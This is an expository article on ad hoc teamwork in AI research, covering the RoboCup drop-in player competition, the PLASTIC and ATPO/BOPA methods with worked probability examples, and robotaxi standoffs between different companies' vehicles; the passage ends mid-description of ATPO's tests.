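# Ad hoc teamwork with unseen partners, and how well it describes AI agents that meet other developers' systems

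## What ad hoc teamwork assumes

Ad hoc teamwork is the artificial intelligence research problem of building an agent that can cooperate with new teammates without prior coordination. In this literature, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a soccer robot or a program that books travel. Researchers design the behaviour of the ad hoc agent. It joins teammates, also called partners, that it does not control and that somebody else may have built.

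Suppose a warehouse has run one manufacturer's robots for years and now buys a single robot from another firm. (Warehouses with robots from different manufacturers are a stock example of the problem; *JaxAHT* (2026), which describes a software library for this research, opens with one.) The new robot has no radio link to the older ones, and tall shelving blocks its view of them. It can see its own aisle, where a pallet that was full an hour ago is half empty and a gap on a shelf has closed. It has to work out from signs like these whether the others are restocking or packing an order, and then do something useful, without getting a score that shows whether it guessed right.

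The scene is harder than the general problem, in which many ad hoc agents can watch their partners and some can exchange messages with them. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) formalised the strict version, in which the ad hoc agent never sees what its partners do.

### The definition and the three assumptions

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of cooperation between language models, traces the field to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. The usual definition comes from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged other researchers to create an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a park abroad and several passers-by run to help. They do not all speak the same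 language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training. They all want the same outcome but have had no chance to agree on who does what. Stone and colleagues expected rescue robots from different countries to face the same problem at an earthquake site, and e-commerce agents to face it when they had to work with older programs that nobody could change any more.

They also proposed a test that grades an individual agent by its team's results. The ad hoc agent replaces a randomly chosen member of a team that already does a task acceptably well, and the team's score is recorded. This is repeated over many tasks and teams, and the better of two ad hoc agents is the one whose teams score more in total. The agent may know the range of tasks and the pool of possible partners in advance, but not which partners it will get. The pool may be infinite and defined by little more than a limit,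 such as that no partner moves faster than two metres a second.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces ad hoc teamwork to three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common goal.

No prior coordination means that the agents cannot assign roles or train together before the task begins. The ad hoc agent can still have prior knowledge. An expert may have told it how partners of this sort tend to behave, or its designers may have given it a library of candidate teams and tasks, with a model of each. In drop-in soccer, the survey's running example, strangers form a side on the spot, and a player can guess that a fast teammate will make a good striker without having played with them.

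No control means that the ad hoc agent cannot rewrite its partners' behaviour or their ways of communicating, though it can still influence them. Stone and colleagues describe two agents, a teacher and a learner, that take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed slot machine. The teacher knows the average payoff of every arm and may pull any of them. The learner can reach only the two worse arms, and after trying each it keeps to whichever has paid best so far. The teacher cannot correct the learner, but it can give up the best payoff for a turn and pull a worse arm to show the learner what that arm pays.

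The wording of the common-goal assumption has changed more than that of any other. In 2010 the agents' goals had to be "perfectly aligned". The 2022 survey allows a teammate to have goals of its own, like a midfielder whose contract pays a bonus for assists, as long as they do not conflict with the common task. A few pages later, it requires only that individual goals not be "purely adversarial" to the shared one. A buyer and a seller who both want a sale but disagree about the price would meet this weaker condition but arguably not the survey's earlier one. The difference matters whenever each agent acts for a different principal, the person or organisation it works for. Relaxing other parts of the definition has caused less trouble. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), for example, lets the designer control several members of the team and still assumes that the rest are not working against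 them.

### A small game

*An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. In each round, two agents choose between two actions at the same time. If they choose the same action, both receive a reward, a numerical score for how well they did. Otherwise, both receive zero. Each agent can see what the other did in earlier rounds.

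A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The partner in this game has one of two policies, and the ad hoc agent does not know which. A stubborn partner always takes the first action. A copying partner repeats whatever the ad hoc agent did in the previous round.

Barrett and Stone draw the payoffs at random. Suppose they are 0.5 for matching on the first action and 1 for matching on the second. The ad hoc agent knows these payoffs, took the first action last time, and has ten rounds left. The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. With the stubborn partner, the agent should take the first action every time, for a total of 5. With the copier, it should switch to the second action immediately. The copier is a round behind, so the agent scores nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total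 of 9.

An ad hoc agent that thinks the two partners equally likely could take the first action in every round and score 5 with either one. It does better, averaging 6.5, if it starts by trying the second action for two rounds. If the partner has followed by the second round, the agent keeps taking the second action and finishes with 9. If the partner has not moved, the agent returns to the first action for the last eight rounds and finishes with 4, one point less than if it had never experimented. Losses of this kind are common. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) notes that a policy trained to do well across a population of partners may earn less with a particular partner than a policy made for that partner alone.

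The experiment depends on the agent learning what its partner did. If the agent could not see the partner's action, it could still identify the partner from its own reward in the second round, which is 1 with a copier and 0 with a stubborn partner. If the reward were hidden too, the two partners would look identical however long the game went on. The agent would then need other evidence, such as a change that the partner's action makes to the surroundings.

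If both actions now give a reward of 1, there are two equally good ways to play, and the agents only need to pick the same one. Such a choice is a convention. Sriraman and colleagues give the examples of a common language and the rule that all cars drive on the right, which lets drivers avoid collisions without knowing where anyone else is going. Agents that train together tend to settle on their own conventions, which can fail when a partner arrives with different ones. The newcomer does not always have to be the one who adapts. In the paper's kitchen example, a new chef can fit in with the existing division of work or try to change it, but trying to change it makes sense only if the other cooks can adapt.

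### Four things that may be hidden

People who call another firm's agent a black box may mean that any of several things is hidden. One is the state of the surroundings, as when shelving blocks the robot's view of the next aisle. The others are the partner's actions, its internal workings (its policy, memory and beliefs about the situation) and its goal. When the goal is hidden, an observer may see a robot lift a box without knowing whether the box is going to a shelf or a lorry.

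The first condition, partial observability, means that the agent sees only part of the state or sees it with error. The standard mathematical model for acting in this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP keeps a probability for every state the world might be in and revises these probabilities after each action and observation.

An agent may be unable to see the state of its environment, its partners' actions, or both. A robot that cannot see the next aisle also cannot see who is working there. But someone who sees a chessboard before and after a move can tell what the move was without having watched it, and someone who hears a colleague hammering through a wall may have no idea what the room looks like. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, sort earlier methods by what each one needs to observe. PLASTIC needs both the full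 state and the partners' actions. BOPA needs the state but not the actions, PO-GPL needs the actions but not the full state, and ATPO, the method in *Making Friends in the Dark*, needs neither. Stone and colleagues (2010) had left open whether teammates can observe each other's actions, listing it among the features that vary from team to team.

A partner's internal workings are hidden in most of the cases the field cares about. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods an agent can use to model another, and Mirsky and colleagues give beliefs, goals and actions as examples of what such methods infer. An agent may need to make such inferences even when it can see its partner's actions. For example, one company's agent may be able to read every change another company's agent makes to a shared file and still have no information about the model or instructions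 behind those changes. This situation is much easier than the one in the warehouse because the partner's actions are visible.

Messages can reveal any of the four if the receiver understands them and has reason to believe them. A protocol, an agreed format and set of rules for messages, lets the receiver understand them. The general definition allows a channel but doesn't require one, and Stone and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope with teammates whether or not it could talk to them. According to *The Collaboration Gap*, earlier work often gave the agents either no direct channel or a known protocol that allowed very little communication.

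### A common goal without a reward signal

The strict version, as in *Making Friends in the Dark*, also assumes that the ad hoc agent has no access to a reward signal from which it could learn the task from scratch. The agents still share a goal, because the paper models the team as working on a cooperative task with a single reward function for all its members.

A reward function defines what counts as success, and a reward signal is a score the agent receives while it acts. The passers-by in the park fully share a goal but receive no score. Similarly, in the 2010 test, the experimenter computes the team's score, but the procedure doesn't require the ad hoc agent to see it.

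Much of the field does give agents a reward signal. In the formal model that *JaxAHT* uses, every agent receives a shared team reward, and an ad hoc agent can learn from it by trial and error. An agent without this signal needs prior knowledge of the task. Ribeiro and Martinho's agent has a library of candidate tasks, each with its own reward function, so it can calculate what would be worth doing if a given candidate were the true task. Agents can also have precise reward signals but no common goal, as may be the case for two trading programs that are each rewarded with the profit on their own account.

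### How zero-shot coordination differs

A related problem, zero-shot coordination, also concerns agents that meet for the first time. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in traffic every day. The firms cannot coordinate on the cars' strategies beforehand, but they can agree on a general method for training them, and the problem is to choose that method. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, also let developers share a learning rule as long as it is not specific to the game. Researchers measure success by comparing self-play, in which an agent works with a copy of itself, with cross-play, in which it works with a separately developed agent.

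Ad hoc teamwork differs from zero-shot coordination mainly in the partners. An ad hoc agent has to work with whatever partners it meets, whereas in zero-shot coordination every partner was built by a designer who was also preparing for unfamiliar partners, and all of them have the same reward. Hu and colleagues add that in the pure form of zero-shot coordination, agents have no time to change their policies once they start interacting.

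Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to show that ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can call for opposite choices. Two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play will each have settled on one of the nine, so the best response to a random member of that population is to pull one of the nine too, which matches about one time in nine, while the 0.9 lever would never match. If both designers were preparing for strangers, both agents should pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

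Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot coordination is part of ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case, while Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, put it outside the field. The classification matters less than what each problem assumes about other developers, and zero-shot coordination assumes more. It also usually assumes that the problem is common knowledge among the agents, which *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) says may be unrealistic for new agents meeting in the real world.

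### Five questions for any case

How closely a real meeting between agents fits these models depends on five things: whether the ad hoc agent can see its partner's actions, whether the two can exchange messages and have an agreed format for them, whether they have a common goal and the ad hoc agent receives a reward signal, what it knows beforehand about its possible partners, and whether it can see the effects of its partner's work. The warehouse robot can't see its partner's actions or exchange messages with it. The two have a common goal, but the robot receives no reward signal. All it knows beforehand about possible partners is what its designers put in the library. It can see the effects of its partner's work, such as the half-empty pallet and the closed gap on the shelf.

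## Robots from different makers that can see each other: RoboCup and robotaxis

When Stone and colleagues set out the ad hoc teamwork challenge in 2010, they suggested testing agents at RoboCup, an annual robotics competition best known for its soccer leagues. Three years later, one of those leagues started a drop-in player competition, in which robots from different universities play on the same side. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the contests of 2013 to 2015, which drew 56 entries from 30 organisations and produced about 85 robot hours of play. As far as the three organisers knew, nobody had run a larger ad hoc teamwork experiment on physical robots.

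Unlike the warehouse robot, soccer robots and driverless taxis have some chance of seeing what their partners do, because they share an open pitch or a public street.

### The drop-in player competition

All the players were NAOs, small humanoid robots. The rules forbade any change to the hardware, so only the software differed. Two sides of five played on a pitch nine metres by six. From 2014, the organisers tried to take the ten robots in each game from ten different teams. They announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours before kick-off and told entrants not to plan together. Nobody assigned a goalkeeper, so a side could play without one or have several robots guarding the same goal. The first robot to walk into its own penalty area got the goalkeeper's privileges, such as handling the ball.

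The robots could send each other messages over a wireless network in a fixed format. By 2015, a message gave the sender's position, the ball's position and speed, and how long ago the sender had last seen the ball. It also included where the sender was walking, where it meant to shoot, what role it intended to play and which roles it suggested for teammates. The format was optional in 2013. The league made it compulsory in 2014 but did not check that robots complied, and some sent nothing or left fields blank. In 2015, a monitoring system kept robots off the pitch until they sent complete messages.

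Even a complete message can be wrong, because a robot that has lost track of its position on the pitch will send the wrong position for itself and probably for the ball. This happened often, especially after the league introduced white goals in 2015. Of the 17 entrants that described their 2014 strategies, eight did not accept everything their teammates sent. Of the 19 that described how they used messages in 2015, seven ignored them, nine used them, and three first checked whether they were plausible. The robot from B-Human, a German team, compared its own sightings of the ball with those a teammate reported. If several matched within a certain time, it began to take that teammate's position and intentions into account.

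So B-Human used sight mainly to check messages. Watching the teammates themselves would have been much harder, because a NAO's camera covers a small part of the pitch at low resolution and all NAOs look the same. The players wore numbers, but no team had software that read them. Some teams cooperated only with robots they could see near the ball.

### Scoring one player on a team of five

Stone and colleagues proposed grading an ad hoc agent by the total score of the teams it joins. This method needs many games. When a simulated soccer league ran a similar competition, goal differences settled only after about half of the possible line-ups had played. Each physical robot had only six to eight games in 2014 and 2015, so a good player could easily land on bad teams, and a robot that never left the sideline could share the credit for a win.

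The organisers therefore added human judges from the competing teams. In 2014, a judge watched one side for half a game and gave up to four points for a well-chosen pass and up to three for receiving one, and deducted two for pushing a teammate. Judges had to ignore goals, which already counted through goal difference. For 2015, the organisers simplified the criteria, replaced goal difference with wins, draws and losses, and gave the judges' scores twice the weight of the results.

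The judges were often confused about when to award points, and some had learned only shortly before the game that they would be judging. Genter and colleagues regard the scores as a loose approximation of how good a teammate each robot was. The scoring also affected how entrants programmed their robots. In 2014, some kept theirs out of goal because they thought a goalkeeper was unlikely to earn points from the judges, even though the team needed one.

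### Three years of results

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Winner | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| Correlation between judges' ranking and ranking by goals or results | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between drop-in rank and rank in the main competition | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Top five drop-in players against the main champion | no match | lost 4–2 | lost 5–0 |

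In the main competition, each team plays with five of its own robots. Success there was a poor predictor of success with unfamiliar teammates, at least once the drop-in contest had more than six entrants. The University of New South Wales won the main competition in 2014 and 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in both years. Part of the mismatch came from robots that did not play. Chile's team came fourth in the main competition in 2014 but second to last in the drop-in, where it failed to field an active robot in some games.

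Practice seems to have helped. The same four German teams finished in the top five in both 2014 and 2015, and all four had played in a drop-in contest at the German Open a few months earlier each year. Using teammates' messages probably helped too, as the top four in 2015 all did. But the fifth-place robot, from NTU RoboPAL in Taiwan, ignored every message, and its strategy was to find the ball and kick it. Very few robots in any of the three years tried to pass.

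At the end of the 2014 and 2015 contests, the five best drop-in players formed a team and played the champion of the main competition. The 2014 team lost 4–2 to opponents who had conceded only one goal in seven games. The 2015 team lost 5–0, with several of its robots going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the designers had prepared these robots for unreliable teammates, and that the robots could not adjust to good ones. One match is thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible, because a robot with weak partners may do best by doing everything itself, and five robots that all do this get in each other's way.

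### PLASTIC: recognising a familiar type of teammate

A robot could use B-Human's check to decide whether to believe a teammate, but not to predict how that teammate was likely to play. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) presents a general method for doing this, called PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation). It uses no messages, but it relies on the agent having experience with earlier teams and on the new team resembling at least one of them.

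The agent builds its library before it meets the new team. In one version, PLASTIC-Model, it records what past teammates did in each situation and trains a decision tree, a simple kind of predictor, to guess what each type of teammate will do next. Experts can also write some of these models by hand. The other version, PLASTIC-Policy, is meant for tasks, such as soccer, that are too complicated to simulate accurately. The agent learns a separate policy for playing with each past team and records how positions on the field changed as they played.

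When the agent joins a team, it gives each stored type a probability, normally the same for all. It then watches. After every step, it looks up how probable each type would have made the action it has just seen, and updates:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − η × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the observed action under that type, and η, which is at most 0.5, sets the speed of learning. The symbol ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

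The standard method, Bayes' rule, would multiply the old probability by p itself. If a teammate then took an action to which a type gave zero probability, that type's probability would drop to zero permanently, even if the type had predicted everything else correctly. This is too harsh when the new team is unlikely to be an exact copy of any stored one. Suppose two types start at 50% each, and the teammate takes an action to which the first gave a probability of 0.9 and the second gave zero. Bayes' rule eliminates the second type immediately. With η at 0.1, the value in the soccer tests, the first type rises only to about 52%, and reaches 72% after ten such observations.

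PLASTIC-Policy then plays the policy for the most probable type. PLASTIC-Model instead plans by simulating many possible futures, drawing a type for each from the current probabilities, and takes the action with the best average outcome. Both keep updating the probabilities as they play, so they can recover from a wrong first guess.

### What PLASTIC gained by watching

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model on a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a 20-by-20 grid. Every predator can see where all the others are. The teammates came from 29 programs that computer science students had written for a class, without any mention of ad hoc teamwork. The agent had only four simple handwritten models, none of which described a student program exactly. Its teams still caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the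 agent copied the student's own predator.

A newcomer with a rough idea of its teammates thus did better than a native member of the team. Some of the advantage came from PLASTIC-Model's ability to plan several moves ahead, rather than from recognising its teammates. In a test with one handwritten type of teammate, whose behaviour the agent already knew in full, planning produced 15.07 captures and copying the teammates produced only 6.12.

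In another test, the agent learned models of 28 student teams and then joined the 29th. It again did better than by copying, though not as well as when its library also included the 29th team. Its results improved when it watched the new team for 100 steps before joining and combined those observations with the older data.

The soccer tests used a simulator and a shortened game in which attackers try to score in one half of the field. The teammates were six programs from the 2013 RoboCup simulation league and a code base that many teams in that league build on. PLASTIC-Policy had practised 100,000 attacks with each of the seven but was not told which one it had joined. With one teammate against two defenders, a single policy trained on the data from all seven scored in 38.2% of attacks. PLASTIC-Policy did better from the start and soon matched an agent that was told its teammate's identity.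 After five attacks, it rated the correct type as most probable 90% of the time. With three teammates against five defenders, it outperformed the single policy from the third attack on. Since the right policy was always in the library, these tests show that PLASTIC can recognise a team it has met before, while the evidence that it can cope with a new one comes from the pursuit game.

Barrett and colleagues also tried an agent that ignored its teammates' movements. It chose among the same seven policies according to how often each had led to a goal. This agent needed about 1,750 attacks to do as well as the single combined policy with one teammate, and 12,000 with three. An attack shows only whether it ended in a goal, and a good policy often fails by bad luck, whereas movements give evidence after every action. Nearly all the speed of adaptation in this task came from seeing the partners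 move.

PLASTIC-Policy compares its teammates' movements with past records, so it does not need to see the commands they send to their motors. It finds the recorded moment that most resembles the current one, then compares how the players moved next in each case. This requires the positions of all the players, which the simulator supplied without error. An agent that cannot see its teammates would have to get its evidence elsewhere, as ATPO does. The teammates in these tests also did not learn or change their behaviour over time.

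Physical robots had nothing like this view of the game. Genter and colleagues thought Barrett's methods could probably be used to build a drop-in player but might run into difficulties, because such a player starts with no information about its teammates and can gather only a little, with errors, during a game. They concluded that the gap between theory and practice in ad hoc teamwork was still large.

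### How robotaxis deal with each other

A robotaxi has much better sensors than a NAO. It uses cameras and often radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software tracks nearby vehicles and estimates where each might go in the next few seconds, typically as a set of possible paths with a probability for each. If a car slows down before a junction with its right indicator on, the software will give a high probability to a right turn and a lower one to going straight on. The taxi chooses a path that is safe given these predictions, then updates the predictions and its path as the other car moves. Like PLASTIC, it uses movement to predict what comes next, but it can do this without knowing who built the other vehicle.

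A robotaxi could sometimes identify another company's vehicle by its appearance. Genter and colleagues note that ad hoc teamwork may be easier when robots look different, because appearance can reveal a robot's abilities. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, runs box-shaped vehicles without steering wheels, which look very different from the white Jaguars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A developer could in principle keep a library of models, one for each rival's driving, much like PLASTIC's library.

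Robotaxis from different makers can usually coordinate by following traffic law. Lanes, traffic lights and right-of-way rules determine who should go. Indicators, brake lights and horns add a few signals with roughly agreed meanings, though even a horn can be ambiguous. Futurism reported that a group of Waymos in San Francisco started honking at each other as they tried to get around a parking lot. There is also no standard signal for asking another driver to reverse into a particular gap while you wait, which human drivers do with a wave or a look.

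Radio could fill the gap, since engineers have standardised messages in which a car broadcasts its position, speed and heading, much as the drop-in robots did. But robotaxis from different companies apparently do not communicate with each other. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news item about a standoff in Texas, states that each car relies on its own sensors and software and cannot communicate with other brands at all. The article cites no company or engineer for this, so it is weak evidence.

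### Standoffs within one company's fleet

Two Waymo cars can fail to coordinate and get stuck, even though they are not an ad hoc team, since one developer controls both. In July 2024, the Oxford AI researcher Jakob Foerster posted a video of this on X. Hayler and colleagues, who include Foerster, cite it as a real case of the tie-breaking problem they gave language models in a game about a narrow tunnel.

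A better-documented case occurred in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. Two empty Waymos touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, according to a company statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. They then blocked the road for a third Waymo coming downhill. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two. Stopping was probably the safe thing to do, but it left three cars in the road instead of two.

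The evidence for other incidents comes from short clips. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes two cars that met in a street with room for one and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. Miami New Times reports on a 21-second video of two Waymos stopped at a junction in Miami Beach while traffic built up behind them.

Better coordination between the two Waymos that collided in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 would have made no difference. Both had stopped when an oncoming vehicle hit one of them at speed and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital.

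Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that engineers can write a software correction and send it to every car in the fleet immediately. A company can only do this with its own software, so Waymo cannot correct a fault in a Tesla.

### Standoffs between companies

By late October 2026, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla were all running driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, which 快科技 calls the only city in the world with all three. That month, pedestrians filmed one car from each company stuck together. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way case and mentions earlier "duels" without giving details. 快科技 reports that a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on in a street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck with them. The Waymo kept inching forward. The Cybercab tried reversing to let it through, but after several moves back and forth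 none of the cars had got past.

A second case followed within days. On 3 November, a passenger in a Cybercab in Austin posted a photograph of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with the car. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays the passenger's explanation that the Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane just as another Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. Unlike in the October standoff, where the street was too narrow for the usual rules to help much, there was a workable convention here about which side to drive on, but one car broke it.

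None of these accounts describes a collision between driverless cars from different companies, but one may still have happened. Videos of comical standoffs spread quickly, whereas a minor collision on an empty street may appear only in the crash reports that companies file with regulators.

It is also hard to tell how common standoffs are, because thousands of ordinary encounters probably go unfilmed. Alvarez cites Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, but this covers all driving, most of it among people, and doesn't count standoffs in which nobody is hurt. Herger may be right that robotaxis trained on the erratic behaviour of humans now face other robotaxis that are erratic in a different way, but two viral incidents are too little evidence to establish this.

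### Why seeing the other car may not be enough

The cars in these standoffs could see each other, which is probably why most of them stopped without touching, but seeing each other did not settle which should go first. Suppose two cars meet where there is room for only one. On each attempt, each car either advances or holds back, and one gets through only if the other holds back. If both use the same fixed rule and the street looks the same from both ends, they will make the same choice every time and stay stuck indefinitely, however good their sensors are.

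A little randomness helps. If each car advances half the time, independently of the other, they have a 50% chance of clearing the street on each attempt and need two attempts on average. If both advance 90% of the time, the chance falls to 18%, and they need between five and six attempts on average.

Cars from different companies may resolve a standoff more easily, because their rules differ. A car that always advances and one that always gives way will get past each other at the first attempt. The October standoff seems to have had one of each, and it is unclear from the account why the Cybercab's reversing failed. Perhaps a third car in the street left it nowhere useful to go. The cars' goals also overlap only partly. Each has to get its own passenger to a destination, so both benefit from clearing the road, but each benefits more if the other reverses.

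Watching each other can help if one car adapts faster than the other. If a car sees a Waymo creep forward for a few seconds, it can reasonably predict that the Waymo will not give way, and back up further. But if both cars adapt at the same speed, both may back up, see that the road is clear, and drive forward again at the same time.

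## ATPO: helping a team whose actions are never seen

Unlike the cars in Austin, which could watch each other, the warehouse robot cannot see its partners. *Making Friends in the Dark*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, presents ATPO (Ad hoc Teamwork for Partially Observable environments), a method designed for agents with roughly this limitation. At each step, an ATPO agent knows the action it just took and gets one observation, such as a sensor reading, which shows part of the state and may be wrong. It never learns what its teammates did, and it receives no reward signal.

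ATPO has a library in which each entry combines a task with one team's way of doing it, so restocking with a fast partner and restocking with a slow partner would be two entries. The agent assumes that one entry matches its actual task and team, that its teammates already know the task, and that nobody joins or leaves the team. It has to work out which entry is correct while helping.

### How a partner becomes part of the surroundings

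A POMDP describes a single agent. It specifies the possible states, the agent's possible actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action (the transition probabilities), the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward function. A team has several agents, so ATPO represents it as a POMDP by treating the teammates as part of the environment.

Take one library entry, number k. Let πₖ(u | x) be the probability that the teammates take action u when the state is x. Let Tₖ(y | x, a, u) be the probability that the state changes from x to y when the ad hoc agent takes action a and the teammates take action u. The agent can then average over everything the teammates might do:

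Pₖ(y | x, a) = Σᵤ πₖ(u | x) × Tₖ(y | x, a, u)

The symbol Σᵤ means the agent adds up the results for every possible u. The teammates' action no longer appears on the left-hand side because the transition probabilities Pₖ now include their habits. For example, if a partner restocks a shelf 80% of the time, the agent treats the shelf as one that refills itself with 80% probability.

This step loses some information. A partner that decides to restock 80% of the time and always succeeds gives the same Pₖ as a partner that always tries and drops the box one time in five. Under the formula, teammates can also react only to the current state. A partner that learns from experience, or that copies what the ad hoc agent just did, can be represented only if the designer adds the relevant history to the state. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses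 a broader family of methods in which a candidate partner may base its choices on everything that has happened so far.

Before the agent joins a team, its designer solves every POMDP in the library with an existing algorithm called Perseus. This produces a policy for each POMDP, which the agent could use to choose actions if it were sure that POMDP was the right one but unsure of the state.

### What the agent computes at each step

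For each entry k, the agent keeps a belief about the state, bₖ(x), which is the probability that the state is x if that entry is true. It also keeps pₖ, the probability that entry k is the true one.

Suppose the agent takes action a and then observes z. For each entry and each state y that the world might now be in, it calculates:

wₖ(y) = Oₖ(z | y, a) × Σₓ Pₖ(y | x, a) × bₖ(x)

The sum on the right predicts how likely state y was before the observation arrived. Oₖ(z | y, a) is the probability of observing z in state y after action a, so multiplying by it favours the states that fit what the agent saw. The agent then adds up wₖ(y) over all the states to get a total, Wₖ, which is the probability that entry k gave to the observation. Both updates follow from these numbers:

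new bₖ(y) = wₖ(y) / Wₖ

new pₖ = pₖ × Wₖ / (p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …)

An entry gains probability when it predicted the observation better than the others did on average. The published formula for pₖ also contains the probability of the agent's own action, which cancels out because it is the same for every entry.

To choose its next action, the agent weights each entry's recommendation by the probability of that entry. With π̂ₖ for the policy that Perseus found for entry k:

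probability of taking action a = Σₖ pₖ × π̂ₖ(a | bₖ)

This has the same effect as picking an entry at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and doing what its policy recommends. Each policy is based on the assumption that its entry is true, so none includes actions to test that assumption. In the matching game described earlier, the ad hoc agent benefited from using two rounds to find out whether its partner would copy it. ATPO never plans an experiment like that, although its random choice of entry may produce one by chance.

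### A shelf that somebody may have filled

Suppose the warehouse robot is watching one shelf that a partner on the far side may restock. The shelf starts each step empty. The library contains two partners. Partner A fills the shelf with probability 0.8, and partner B with probability 0.3. The robot's sensor reports whether the shelf is full or empty and is right 90% of the time. At first, the robot assigns equal probability to A and B.

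The sensor reads "full". If the partner is A, the robot gets this reading either because the shelf is full and the sensor is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or because the shelf is empty and the sensor is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The total, 0.74, is W for partner A. The same sum for partner B is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. The new probability of A is therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.34), or 0.69. A second "full" reading raises it to 0.83 and a third to 0.91.

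If the robot had seen the shelf without error, the three fillings would have raised the probability of A to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten therefore delays the robot in identifying its partner but doesn't prevent it from doing so. When the partner really is A, each reading provides on average about 62% as much evidence as a clear view of the shelf, so the robot needs about 1.6 times as many steps to become equally sure.

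The robot does this calculation without finding out what its partner did. When it gives A a probability of 0.91, it follows the policy for A 91% of the time. If that policy is to leave the shelf alone and the policy for B is to help fill it, the robot will still try to help about one time in eleven.

### BOPA, which sees the state but not the actions

ATPO's forerunner, BOPA (Bayesian Online Prediction for Ad hoc teamwork, 2021), also works without seeing actions or rewards, but it sees the full state at every step. Its update is much shorter. If the state changes from x to y after the agent takes action a, the agent multiplies each entry's probability by Pₖ(y | x, a) and rescales the results to add up to 1. ATPO's formulas reduce to this one when the sensor shows the whole state without error.

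Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments* (2025), reports BOPA's results in Panic Buttons, a game in which two agents on a small grid must press two buttons at the same time. The library held three arrangements of the buttons. BOPA could see its partner's position but was not told which arrangement was in use. On a five-by-five grid with a partner that played optimally, it needed 5.8 steps on average. An agent that was told the arrangement needed 5.3, and one that moved at random needed about 105.

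BOPA began to struggle when its partner gave misleading evidence. With a partner that skipped its turn 30% of the time, BOPA took an average of 8.5 steps on the same grid, compared with 6.7 for the informed agent. With a partner that moved at random, BOPA averaged 169 steps and the informed agent 86, though both varied enormously from game to game. BOPA has to infer the task from its partner's progress, so it learns little when the partner makes no progress.

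### The tests of ATPO

Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO in 11 simulated domains with two agents each. Six are navigation problems in which the agents must reach two destinations, one on an open grid and five on maps with walls, called NTU, ISR, MIT, Pentagon and CIT. Three are versions of pursuit, in which two agents corner a moving prey. In one version the ad hoc agent does not know the required capture positions, in another it does not know its partner's behaviour, and in the third it knows neither. In the power plant domain, a robot helps a human who is either exploring the rooms or clearing toxic waste. The last domain is Overcooked, a cooking game in which the ad hoc agent brings onions and plates to a cook. Ribeiro and colleagues report 70 POMDPs across these domains, though the library sizes they list add up to 68.

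In each domain, each type of agent played 32 trials of 50 to 85 steps. At the start of each trial, the experimenters drew the true POMDP at random from the library. Reaching the goal normally added 100 points, and each step before that subtracted one.

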